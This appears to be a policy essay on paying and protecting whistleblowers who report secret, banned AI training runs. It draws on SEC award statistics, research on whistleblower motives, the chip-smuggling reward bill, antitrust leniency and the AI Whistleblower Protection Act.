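In the fiscal year ending September 2025, the SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips and made awards to 48 people. About 12,000 of the tips came from two people, who had sent about 14,000 the year before. Two senders also accounted for 7,000 tips in fiscal 2023, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*

| Fiscal year | Tips | Tips without the two prolific senders | People awarded | Total awarded |
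|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | 11,000 | 68 | $600 million |
| 2024 | 25,000 | 11,000 | 47 | $255 million |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 15,000 | 48 | $60 million |

(A larger figure also circulates. The SEC received 53,753 "tips, complaints, and referrals" in fiscal 2025, as reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), but that covers far more than the whistleblower programme.)

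In 2025 the SEC made 48 awards, one for every 560 tips it received, or one for every 310 if the two most prolific tipsters are excluded. Both ratios slightly understate the chance of an award, because most of the people paid in 2025 had sent their tips years earlier, when the SEC received fewer. But 48 awards would be less than 1 per cent even of the roughly 5,200 tips it received in fiscal 2019.

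Only about one in seven people who received a final decision from the SEC on their award application in fiscal 2025 won an award. The SEC issued final denials to 275 people that year.

Awards recovered somewhat in fiscal 2026, to more than $158 million for 65 people (WilmerHale, *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One*, 2026), even though the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). Smoak, who writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, thinks the agency has become stingier but is still strongly committed to the programme (*SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026).

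A few whistleblowers get most of the money. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) reports that by August 2026 three people had received nearly 90 per cent of the money awarded so far that year. The article's title is wrong by its own figures, which put the average award at more than $3 million, up from $1.25 million the year before. But the median award, under $500,000, is a better guide to what an ordinary successful whistleblower can expect, and an engineer who has read about the SEC's record award of $279 million in 2023 may be disappointed.

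Future awards may shrink because the SEC is bringing fewer cases. WilmerHale counts 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, down from 583 in fiscal 2024. Over the same period, the amount the SEC obtained in orders fell from $8.2 billion to about $1.1 billion. Even if whistleblowers had prompted every 2026 case and the SEC collected every dollar, awards at the maximum rate of 30 per cent would total about $330 million. An insider's expected reward therefore falls when the SEC enforces less, while the insider's risks stay the same.

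The SEC hasn't made public how many people read the tips. A spokesman declined to tell Bloomberg Law how many staff handled them, and Grassley complained that he couldn't work out how many of the agency's 1,512 enforcement positions and 173 legal ones involved whistleblower claims. The best available figure is second-hand, a 2023 estimate of 30 to 50 people cited in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). If there were 50, each would have had 540 tips to read in fiscal 2025, or about two every working day.

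There may now be fewer. The SEC as a whole lost 17 per cent of its staff during fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026). When the GAO, Congress's audit office, interviewed 61 SEC employees about the changes, 33 said that colleagues with unique knowledge or specialist expertise had left.

The flood of useless tips looks like support for a common objection, that offering money for true reports also attracts false ones. Beri and Baker reply that a false tip does little harm unless it succeeds. They rely on work by the legal scholar Yehonatan Givati, and the reasoning is easy to put in figures. A company compares its gain from breaking the law with the extra penalty it can expect for doing so:

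(chance of a penalty if guilty − chance of a penalty if innocent) × penalty

If a company faces a $40 million penalty, with a 50 per cent chance of being penalised if it breaks the law and a 1 per cent chance if it obeys, breaking the law raises its expected penalty by $19.6 million. If false tips increased the chance of penalising an innocent company to 20 per cent, that difference would fall to $12 million, because obeying the law would protect the company less. False tips that the regulator dismisses don't change either chance.

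Because the SEC pays only after a successful case, a liar has to fool investigators and probably a judge to earn anything. But investigators still need time to find the good tip among the others. A four-month delay hardly matters in a fraud that lasts for years, but a 90-day training run would be over by then. The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five in fiscal 2025, but it has no equally simple way to deal with people who send thousands of tips.

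An AI office should have an easier job than the SEC, because far fewer people work on advanced AI training than own shares. A tip about a training run can also include facts that an inspector can check quickly, such as the data centre's address and the number of chips.

The SEC's secrecy makes the programme hard to judge from outside. When it announces an award, it doesn't disclose which case the tip helped with, what percentage it paid or how the whistleblower knew about the misconduct. Some secrecy is necessary to protect identities, but a 2022 Bloomberg Law investigation, as recounted by Financial Advisor, found that it went far beyond what the law required. The investigation also found that clients of firms employing three former SEC officials had won more than $420 million. Those firms may be good at choosing cases, but the SEC publishes too little for outsiders to check.

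### Thirty famous whistleblowers

The SEC pays people who report, but its awards don't show that the money made anyone report, since some of the winners would have come forward without it.

Ethan Beri, of Oxford University, and Mauricio Baker, of the research organisation RAND, studied why people report wrongdoing. They took lists of notable whistleblowers from Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers, and drew 30 cases at random from those since 1970. The cases range from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and the wrongdoing.

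The percentages are often ranges because some facts were missing. For example, if 17 people suffered retaliation, 10 did not and 3 cases are unclear, the true share who suffered it is between 57 and 67 per cent.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation at fault | At least 90% |
| Took part in the wrongdoing | 20–33% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
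| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |

Some of the majority who had moral motives also had a grudge or hoped for money. Markopolos is the only one who may have been motivated solely by money. Beri and Baker knew that whistleblowers like to present themselves as selfless, so they compared each account with other people's versions and with the incentives of colleagues who had kept quiet. That helps, but a journalist's profile of a hero is still poor evidence of whether that person wanted money.

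The retaliation ranged from harassment to dismissal, and four people received death threats. Fear of retaliation discouraged reporting in at least 43 per cent of cases, and doubt that anyone would act on the report did so in at least 40 per cent. An agency might reduce that doubt by visibly acting on the tips it receives, but not by offering a bigger reward.

The 27 per cent figure is easy to misread. Only four of the 30 reported through a legal process that could have paid them, so the others had little prospect of a reward to motivate them. The sample is also small. Even if it had been drawn at random from all whistleblowers, eight out of 30 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 14 to 44 per cent.

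They aren't a random sample, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. The lists contain people who reported, got results and became well known. Someone whose tip was ignored is unlikely to have a Wikipedia entry, and someone who never reported can't be on the list. The sample also under-represents anonymous whistleblowers, who seldom become famous.

This matters most for the question of rewards. Imagine 100 insiders who know about serious wrongdoing in an industry that offers no reward. Ten report it, all because their consciences trouble them, and 90 stay silent. A $5 million reward might have persuaded none of the 90 to report, or it might have persuaded 30, quadrupling the number of reports. A researcher who interviews the ten will get the same answers either way, and will conclude that whistleblowers act on principle.

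So the dataset can't show whether paying insiders works, and the finding that at least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers had a moral motive isn't evidence that it doesn't. Beri and Baker recommend rewards, but they rely on other research for the effect of money. Their cases are more useful for showing what whistleblowers go through and when.

At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is fairly prompt, since the misconduct typically lasted about three years in cases where its length was known. But if an insider took even six months to decide whether to report a secret training run, the model would already be finished.

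### Telling the company first

Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported inside their own organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually told somebody outside it. Employers fear that, with rewards on offer, a worker who might have told the compliance office about a mistake will go straight to the government, and the company will lose its chance to fix the problem in a week.

The SEC tries to avoid this by making it safe to report internally first. Whistleblowers who do so may get a higher percentage. If they go to the SEC within 120 days of telling the company, it treats their information as if it had arrived the day they told the company, so anyone who tips off the SEC in the meantime doesn't get ahead of them. Auditors and compliance staff, whose job is to find problems, generally can't claim a reward until 120 days after raising the matter internally, unless they reasonably believe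 that investors are about to be seriously harmed or that the company is obstructing an investigation.

Whistleblowers who could earn large rewards seem to try their employers first. For a 2010 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had brought qui tam suits against drug companies. Of the 22 who were insiders, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally. The interviews can't show how many would have done so without the prospect of a reward, but they suggest that it doesn't stop most people from talking to their managers.

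The law on retaliation has probably done more to lead people to report outside their companies. Paul Somers, an executive at the property company Digital Realty, complained to senior managers about suspected securities violations and lost his job before he had told the SEC. In 2018 the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. The SEC received a record number of tips that year, and according to Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018), the ruling was probably part of the reason.

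For an AI ban, the value of internal reporting depends on whether the company knows it is breaking the rules. Telling the person in charge is the fastest way to stop a run that has passed the licensing threshold by accident. But if that person ordered the violation, an internal report warns the company, just as notice of a citizen suit would. An AI programme should therefore give credit for internal reports without requiring them.

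### Comparing people with and without a reward

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales tested whether money brings people forward by comparing settings where a reward is available with settings where it isn't. They collected 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, before the SEC programme existed, and identified who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases with an outside detector, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent.

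Employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in industries where qui tam suits were less likely to be available. Health care companies often bill the government, so their employees can bring these suits.

Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had been dismissed, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. That is worse than in Beri and Baker's sample, and it makes health care workers' willingness to come forward more striking.

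The comparison has two weaknesses. Health care may differ from other industries in other ways, for instance because so many employees see the bills. The study also measured who exposed each fraud first, not how many frauds were exposed. If rewards led employees to report frauds that a newspaper would have uncovered a month later, employees' share of first reports would rise without any more frauds being exposed. For a training run, though, learning about it a month earlier would still be useful.

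A list of exposed frauds also leaves out the ones that stayed hidden. In a later paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, the same three economists used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 to estimate how many there are. Andersen's former clients had to hire new auditors and came under extra scrutiny, so more of their frauds than usual should have come out. By comparing these companies with others, the economists estimated that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. In the other cases, someone in the accounts department presumably knew about the fraud and didn't report it.

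Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez Cavazos studied the effect of the amount of money at stake more directly in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021). Federal appeals courts disagree about parts of the False Claims Act, and some of their rulings change what a whistleblower can expect to gain by suing. The researchers could therefore compare suits in regions where the incentive had changed with those in regions where it hadn't. Stronger incentives led to more suits. The government also investigated the suits for longer, joined a larger share of them and settled a larger share.

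The last two results are the best evidence against the objection about false tips. If the extra money had mainly attracted opportunists, we would expect the government to have joined a smaller share of the suits. Instead, the additional relators seem to have brought cases at least as good as the earlier ones. But the result may not fully apply to a tip programme, because a relator has to persuade a lawyer to invest in a lawsuit, while anyone can fill in the SEC's form in an evening.

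In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared two groups of companies. One group already faced a similar threat from whistleblowers under state laws, because state pension funds owned their shares, so the SEC programme should have made less difference to them. The other group was newly exposed. After 2010 the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by roughly 12 to 22 per cent at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. Together with the drop in Medicare spending that Leder-Luis found after successful qui tam suits, this suggests that rewards change companies' behaviour as well as employees'.

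All this evidence comes from fraud cases, and rewards may work differently for AI. A fraud takes money from identifiable victims, and an employee who sees it usually recognises it as wrong. An engineer on a banned training run may believe in the project, and a moderate reward is then less likely to change their mind. But an engineer who already has doubts has a reason to report that few accountants have, because the danger extends to their own family.

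### Money and conscience

Paying people to do the right thing may also make them less willing to do it for its own sake, an effect psychologists call *crowding out*. If most whistleblowers act at least partly on principle, as Beri and Baker found, rewards could deter more reports than they prompt. An engineer might keep quiet, for example, to avoid appearing to have informed on colleagues for money.

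Experiments can test this because the researcher decides who is offered a reward. In a typical experiment, one participant plays a manager who can make money by breaking a rule and harming others. Another plays an employee who sees the violation and can report it at some personal cost. The researcher randomly chooses which employees are eligible for a reward, so a difference in reporting between the two groups can be attributed to the reward. The data also include employees who stay silent.

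Beri and Baker summarise a review of such experiments by Wallmeier (2023), which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing but that the evidence on crowding out is conflicting.

In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo found that money increased reporting in the laboratory and did little to weaken the influence of other people's approval or disapproval. For *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel gave more than 2,000 employees a description of illegal conduct at work and varied the legal incentives for reporting it. Money added little when people found the conduct morally outrageous. When they didn't, a large reward helped, but a small one could be worse than none, apparently because it made reporting seem like a badly paid job rather than a duty.

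These results can be reconciled if rewards work when they are big enough to matter and the danger lies in token payments. The SEC's 10 per cent minimum helps prevent token payments in large cases. Wang quotes the Senate committee behind the programme, which wanted rewards ample enough to make up for the risk of "career suicide". An AI researcher would probably need a much larger reward than a bookkeeper to make up for that risk.

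Laboratory participants usually play for a few dollars and don't risk their careers, and people who answer a questionnaire risk even less. The experiments are good evidence of the direction of the effect but can't show how large a reward needs to be. The drug-company whistleblowers whom Kesselheim's team interviewed faced something closer to the real decision. They gave integrity, altruism, public safety and self-preservation as their reasons, and none cited the money, although all received some. Half had stress-related health problems, and most felt that the payment had not been worth what they went through.

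Those interviews have the same flaw as Beri and Baker's cases, since everyone in them had already decided to sue. But they do show that a legal right to a large payment doesn't deter people who have other reasons for acting. A reward can also help people act on their conscience, because someone who wants to report but has a mortgage may not be able to afford to without the money.

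## Designing a reward for reporting banned AI work

The closest existing design for a reward for reporting banned AI work comes from a bill about smuggled chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the restrictions. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which the Senate passed on 20 May 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce pay people who report violations.

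BIS has few staff and often can't see where chips go after their first sale. In mid-2025 it had one officer to investigate violations across Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald 2025). Its biggest recent case came from outsiders. TechInsights, a research firm, examined an AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei and found that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC appeared to have made it. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a $1 billion fine in that case could have earned the discoverers up to $300 million. Grunewald works at IAPS, which recommends the whistleblower reward programme.

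### What the chip bill offers

Any award would be 10 to 30 per cent of the fine that the government collects, as under the SEC programme. But the SEC must pay whistleblowers who meet its conditions, whereas the Secretary of Commerce "may" pay, and so could give an informant nothing. Insiders would have to risk their careers without knowing whether they would be paid, and the officials deciding might prefer to stay on good terms with the company. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Kean, 2026), a House version, would remove some of that doubt by requiring the Secretary to pay whenever the fine exceeds $1 million.

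People who aren't US citizens can qualify for a reward unless they are on one of three government lists of sanctioned or restricted parties. An AI reward program should copy this rule, because many researchers at American developers are foreign and a secret training run might use chips abroad.

The Secretary would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if so, to open a formal investigation. If an engineer reported a 90-day training run on day 14, the agency could wait until day 74 to act, with only 16 days of training left. A two-day deadline for a first assessment would suit an AI ban better.

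The rules for compliance staff fit a training run even less well. The bill generally denies awards to people who learned of a violation by handling a company's internal legal complaints, checking its compliance or auditing it. They can still collect if 120 days have passed since they told their supervisor or a senior legal or compliance officer. If the 120 days must pass before they go to the government, as at the SEC, a compliance officer who discovered the run and told the company on the first day would have to wait until a month after training ended to report it and still qualify for an award.

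Compliance staff need not wait if the company is obstructing an investigation, or if they reasonably believe a report is necessary to stop conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm". That phrase suits fraud, but an insider reporting a model capable of killing people shouldn't have to rely on the argument that it would also cause financial harm. An AI version could waive the wait for any violation that might be complete within 120 days. It should also specify whether outside evaluators, whom developers hire to test models for dangerous abilities, count as compliance staff. If they do, the rule would discourage reports from some of the few outsiders who see a model before its release.

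The same exceptions cover people who obtained their information by committing a crime. Read literally, the bill lets someone who stole a company's files collect an award after telling the company and waiting 120 days. IAPS pointed out this problem in the original bill, and the Senate's text still has it. A blanket exclusion would also be wrong, because the best evidence of a secret training run would be logs that an engineer may have no right to copy.

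Awards would come from a new fund that receives the fines from cases based on whistleblowers' information. The fund could also pay for reviewing tips and, once all outstanding awards are paid, for other enforcement. IAPS would drop the spending on other enforcement, because it might tempt BIS to seek unjust penalties to raise revenue.

Grunewald expects fines to start financing the fund within a year or two. BIS cases already produce such fines, with an inflation-adjusted median of $13 million a year since 1996 and hundreds of millions in a few of those years. A new AI department would have no such income, because it would police only a few companies and, if the ban worked, would collect no fines.

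#### Where the bill stands

The Senate took up the bill by unanimous consent before its Banking Committee had finished with it, according to the Congressional Record's *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*. The bill still needs to pass the House. In June, Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, tried to attach his version to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House Rules Committee allowed votes on more than 300 amendments and blocked hundreds of others, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*. Kean's proposal was apparently among those blocked, since the floor list in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* includes his amendment on counter-drone research but none from him on chips.

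The full House has since passed its defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Three other chip bills seem to have taken the places available in the Senate's defence bill. A July news report on the website of the Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), listed the three in a package of changes to that bill. In August a coalition of conservative groups urged House leaders to keep the same three, in a letter that the Foundation for American Innovation published as *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026). The letter doesn't mention whistleblower rewards.

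Negotiators were still working on the defence bill in mid-November and expected to release the final text in December, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). They could still add the reward programme. If they don't, the House will have to pass it separately before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, or its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

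### How large the reward should be

*A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016), by the legal scholar Yehonatan Givati, models an employer who decides whether to break the law and an employee who decides whether to report it. He found that the best reward rises with the employer's gain from the violation and what the employee personally stands to lose by reporting.

An employee who cares only about money won't report a violation if the reward is less than what reporting would cost them. The employer's gain also matters, because a more profitable violation takes a larger expected penalty to deter. If the penalty is $500 million, a 20 per cent chance of paying it deters a violation worth $100 million, but a violation worth $300 million requires a 60 per cent chance. The government can increase the chance by offering a larger reward, because employees differ in how much they have to lose and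 some will report only if the reward is higher.

Large rewards make sense for AI insiders because they often own valuable shares and their employer might expect to make billions from a banned model. If the model is worth more than the fine, the fine won't deter the company even if it's certain to be caught. A report would still be valuable because the agency could stop the training.

The reward must also be smaller than the sanction. If an employee could collect $600 million for reporting a violation that cost the employer $500 million, the two could stage the violation and share the $100 million profit. Paying only a share of the fine prevents this. In Grunewald's example, a company that staged a violation would pay $10 million and its accomplice would receive at most $3 million, so together they would lose at least $7 million. An employee could still trick an innocent employer into a violation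 and then report it, but Grunewald found no known examples of this in other successful programmes.

#### A break-even calculation

Suppose a ban statute sets a $500 million fine for a secret training run. An engineer thinks a tip has a 10 per cent chance of leading the government to collect it, and expects to lose $10 million in shares and future pay by reporting. Money alone is a sufficient reason to report if

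share × 0.10 × $500 million ≥ $10 million

The share must therefore be at least 20 per cent. Under the chip bill's rules, the engineer would expect $5 million at the minimum share and $15 million at the maximum, so the decision whether to report would depend on the share the Secretary was likely to award.

The required share is sensitive to the assumptions. If the chance of collection is 5 per cent, or the engineer expects to lose $20 million, the share rises to 40 per cent, more than either the SEC or the chip bill allows. If the fine is only $41 million, about three times the cost of renting 3,200 H100 chips for 90 days, the share would be 244 per cent.

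This calculation assumes that the engineer doesn't mind risk. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them, so that falling from $20 million to $10 million hurts as much as rising from $20 million to $40 million helps. Suppose an engineer with $20 million is certain to lose half by reporting and has a 10 per cent chance of being paid a reward. To offset the 90 per cent chance of ending up with half their original wealth, the reward would have to leave them with that wealth doubled nine times, which would take more than $10 billion. Real people don't calculate like this, and some would report on principle for nothing. But the example suggests that Congress could achieve more by making payment more likely than by raising the percentage paid.

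The company can also pay for silence, perhaps with extra shares that vest after the project ends. If the award is 20 per cent, the first engineer gains nothing on average by reporting, so a small bribe would be enough. If it is 30 per cent, reporting is worth $5 million after costs. To outbid the reward for all 30 people who know about the training run in the earlier example, the company would have to spend $150 million to avoid an expected fine of $50 million. It might still do so if it also faced dissolution.

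### When there is no fine to share

A share of fines is worth nothing if the only penalties are prison and dissolution, as in the Sanders and Casar bill. A dissolved company may leave assets behind, but its lenders and landlord would claim them, and the government could make its own claim only if the statute also imposed a fine.

Adding a fine wouldn't be enough if it grew with the violation, because an informant could earn more by waiting. Renting the 3,200 chips costs about $154,000 a day at the $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier. If the penalty is three times what the developer has spent, a tip that stops the training on day 14 leads to a penalty of about $6.5 million and an award of at most $1.9 million. A tip on day 90 could earn more than $12 million, but the model would already be finished.

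A flat fine would remove that problem, but a developer caught early may not yet have broken the law. A run just large enough to reach 10^25 operations in 90 days doesn't cross the licensing threshold until the last day, and by day 14 the developer has done about 16 per cent of the work. The chip bill would reward tips about people who attempt or conspire to break the export rules, as well as those who succeed. A ban statute should likewise impose the full fine on anyone who starts an unlicensed run intending to cross the threshold.

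The government could also confiscate the chips and share their value with the whistleblower. Grunewald values 100,000 H100s at about $2.5 billion, or $25,000 each, so 3,200 would be worth up to $80 million. The chip bill lists forfeited property among the results its programme should reward, but it calculates awards only from fines, so a tip that led only to a seizure would apparently earn nothing. Another problem is that the chips in the earlier example belong to a landlord who may have done nothing wrong.

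Some violators can't pay a large fine. Grunewald notes that chip smugglers often work through small resellers in Singapore or Malaysia that don't have the money and that American courts can't easily reach. A developer could create the same problem by using a shell company. People sometimes report without a reward from BIS, though a ban shouldn't depend on that. IAPS describes how an anonymous tip led Singapore to arrest three people over $390 million worth of AI servers.

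### Other ways to pay

#### A fixed payment

In 1955, Congress offered up to $500,000 (about $6 million today) for original information about nuclear weapons or material that someone had illegally made, acquired or brought into the country. The law doesn't require the government to collect a fine before paying the reward. It also lets officials admit a foreign informant and the informant's family as permanent residents. A similar residency provision would mean a lot to an AI engineer whose visa depends on their employer.

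An AI programme could pay a fixed sum as soon as inspectors confirmed that a banned training run was under way. Confirming this should be much easier than winning a case and collecting $500 million. If the chance of payment rose from 10 to 60 per cent, the engineer who doesn't mind risk would need a reward of about $17 million to make up for a $10 million loss. The cautious engineer with $20 million would need about $22 million, instead of more than $10 billion.

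Ten payments a year of $22 million each would total $220 million, more than BIS's entire 2025 budget of $191 million. But ten confirmed secret training runs a year would be a more serious problem than the cost of the rewards. A reward fund financed by fines would be empty if enforcement succeeded, so the money should come from licence fees or from a sum that Congress sets aside in advance. Insiders might not trust a promise that a later Congress could decline to fund.

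Fixed payments make staged violations more attractive. A shell company could spend about $2 million on the first two weeks of a banned run on rented chips, and an accomplice could collect $22 million for reporting it. The threat of prison should discourage most people from trying this. The agency could also pay part of the reward at once and the rest only after it had established who was behind the project.

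#### A minimum award

Congress could keep the percentage but guarantee a minimum, for example by paying informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fine or $20 million, whichever is greater. A large fine would still increase the reward. The minimum has to be a dollar amount so that informants are paid even if there is no fine.

A guaranteed minimum share still helps when there is a fine to pay the reward from. The Treasury's reward programme for tips about money laundering, which IAPS dates to 2020, at first capped rewards at 30 per cent of the fine but set no minimum. Congress added a 10 per cent minimum two years later.

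#### Compensation for lost shares

The government could also reduce what the insider loses. If $8 million of the engineer's $10 million loss is in shares and the government replaces them, the loss falls to $2 million and the break-even share of the fine falls from 20 to 4 per cent.

The shares are hard to value because the report itself may destroy the company. The law could use the price investors last paid before the banned training began, so that an insider wouldn't profit from any rise the secret project caused. It would also need to cap the payment, because executives usually own the most shares and may have ordered the violation, and taxpayers would object to buying them out at full price. This remedy would do little for junior staff, contractors and the landlord's technicians, who own few shares or none.

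#### Fine-insured bounties

In his blog post *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposes requiring everyone to have an insurer that will pay their fines. This ensures in advance that someone can pay, and the money goes to whoever proves the offence. He calls this a *fine-insured bounty*. The insurer then has a reason to watch its clients, charge risky ones more and refuse the worst.

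A statute could require anyone who controls more than 1,000 advanced AI chips to insure against a $500 million fine. If an insurer put the chance of a violation at 1 per cent a year, the policy would cost about $5 million a year plus expenses. The insurer would probably demand access to the computing logs. Because the insurance would cover the fine, an insider who reported a training run in its second week could be paid even if the developer had no assets.

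A developer planning a secret run would presumably avoid buying insurance, so the law would have to bar chip sellers and data centres from serving uninsured customers. Congress would also have to override some rules, such as California's ban on insuring deliberate wrongdoing. If informants brought the cases themselves, as Hanson intends, they would face the same constitutional objection as relators. An American version would be legally safer if the agency brought the cases and paid the bounty afterwards.

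Insurance also weakens the protection against staged violations. If an insurer pays the company's $500 million fine and an employee collects it as a reward, the company and the employee can stage a violation and split the money. Limiting the employee's share to 20 per cent doesn't solve this, because the company still pays nothing. To prevent it, the insurer would need a right to recover the money from the company, and the executives would still have to face prison.

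Hanson's *Foom Liability* (2023), which deals with AI directly, would instead make developers pay for harm their AI causes, and would multiply the damages if, for instance, the system had deceived people or improved itself. This could make developers more careful, but nobody would earn anything by reporting a training run before it hurt someone.

| Method | Who pays | Payment if the run stops in week two | Main weakness |
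|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fines | The developer | Little or nothing, unless the fine is flat | The government may collect no fine |
| Fixed payment | Taxpayers or licensed developers | The full amount | People may stage violations |
| Minimum award | The developer, with public money making up any shortfall | At least the minimum | People may stage violations |
| Compensation for shares | Taxpayers or licensed developers | The value of the lost shares | It does little for junior staff and contractors |
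| Fine-insured bounty | The developer's insurer | The full bounty | A secret developer may not buy insurance |

A fixed payment plus a percentage of any large fine looks best. It gives an insider a fairly dependable sum for reporting early, and it needs no new insurance market. Compensation for shares could be added for senior researchers whom the fixed sum would not persuade.

### Immunity for insiders who took part

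Few engineers will report for money if they expect to go to prison for their own part in the training. Under both the chip bill and the SEC programme, people who took part in a violation can collect awards but get no protection from prosecution.

Antitrust law offers a precedent. Secret price-fixing is hard to prove without a confession, so the Justice Department promises not to prosecute the first cartel member that confesses and cooperates. Since 1993, a company that meets the conditions before an investigation begins has received this protection automatically, and so have its employees who cooperate. Applications rose from roughly one a year to more than one a month. A separate policy covers individuals who come forward without their employer.

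Only the first cartel member to confess gets full protection, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. The economist Nathan Miller found in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) that the department discovered more cartels just after the 1993 change, and then fewer than before it. We would expect this pattern if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. The later fall could also mean that cartels had learned to hide better, though deterrence fits Miller's model better.

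Rewards seem to strengthen the effect. *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), by Maria Bigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment in which participants played companies that could fix prices and report each other. Leniency for those who reported deterred some cartels, but the surviving cartels kept their prices high. When informants could also earn a reward, participants reported cartels systematically and prices fell to the competitive level.

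Unlike a cartel, a secret training run may involve only one company, so the race to report would be among its staff. If 30 people could each go to prison for up to 20 years, and the first to report would go free with $22 million, the executives would have to trust all 30. They could tell fewer people, but that would make the training harder to carry out.

Congress would have to decide whether a project's leaders can qualify for immunity. The Justice Department generally refuses leniency to individuals who forced others to take part or clearly led the scheme. That seems fair, but in Bigoni's experiment, excluding the ringleader led to higher prices without deterring any more cartels. While a banned model is still in training, stopping the training matters more than punishing any one person, so even the chief executive should be able to get immunity in exchange for a full confession. Congress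 could still deny the reward to anyone who planned the project.

A few engineers might join a secret project in order to report it later and collect a large reward, but developers would know this and would have to suspect every recruit. A stricter rule could limit immunity to people who report within 30 days of learning that the training is illegal. This would encourage early reports, but anyone who missed the deadline would have a strong reason to stay silent. The law could avoid that problem by reducing the reward over time while keeping immunity available until the agency learns of the training run.

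The promise of immunity would have to bind federal prosecutors, because an assurance from the AI agency alone would give little protection. The process would also have to be quick. In antitrust cases, a lawyer can telephone the Justice Department and reserve a client's place in line, called a *marker*, while gathering the evidence. An AI programme could grant a marker to anyone who named the developer and the data centre on the day of the call. Inspectors could then go to the data centre before the lawyers had finished the immunity agreement.

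## Protecting AI insiders from retaliation: the bills of 2025 and 2026

Immunity would protect an insider from prosecution, but an employer could still dismiss them, cancel their shares or sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI pressed Daniel Kokotajlo and other departing employees to sign away the right to criticise it. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the terms covered even criticism based only on public facts. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them.

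In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that whistleblower laws don't cover dangers that are still legal. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about the agreements that year, according to his office.

OpenAI's promise didn't stop other companies from using similar terms. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against whistleblowers. But an employee who can't predict what a court will do still has a reason to keep quiet.

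### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460. The Senate sent Grassley's bill to its Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, which had not acted on it by March 2026.

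The Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It would apply beyond AI companies, because it treats anyone in commerce who pays for a person's work as an employer. It would also protect people who report violations by someone other than their employer. For example, the owner of a data centre couldn't dismiss a technician for reporting a customer's secret training run. In the earlier example of a secret run, the Act would therefore cover the 30 people who know what the run is and most of the 170 who see only unusual activity.

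Workers could report any of these:

- a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security
- a security weakness that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI.

A worker whose belief turns out to be wrong is still protected if the belief was reasonable. That would help under a vague ban, because an engineer could report a model that seemed to "greatly" accelerate AI research without being sure that a court would agree.

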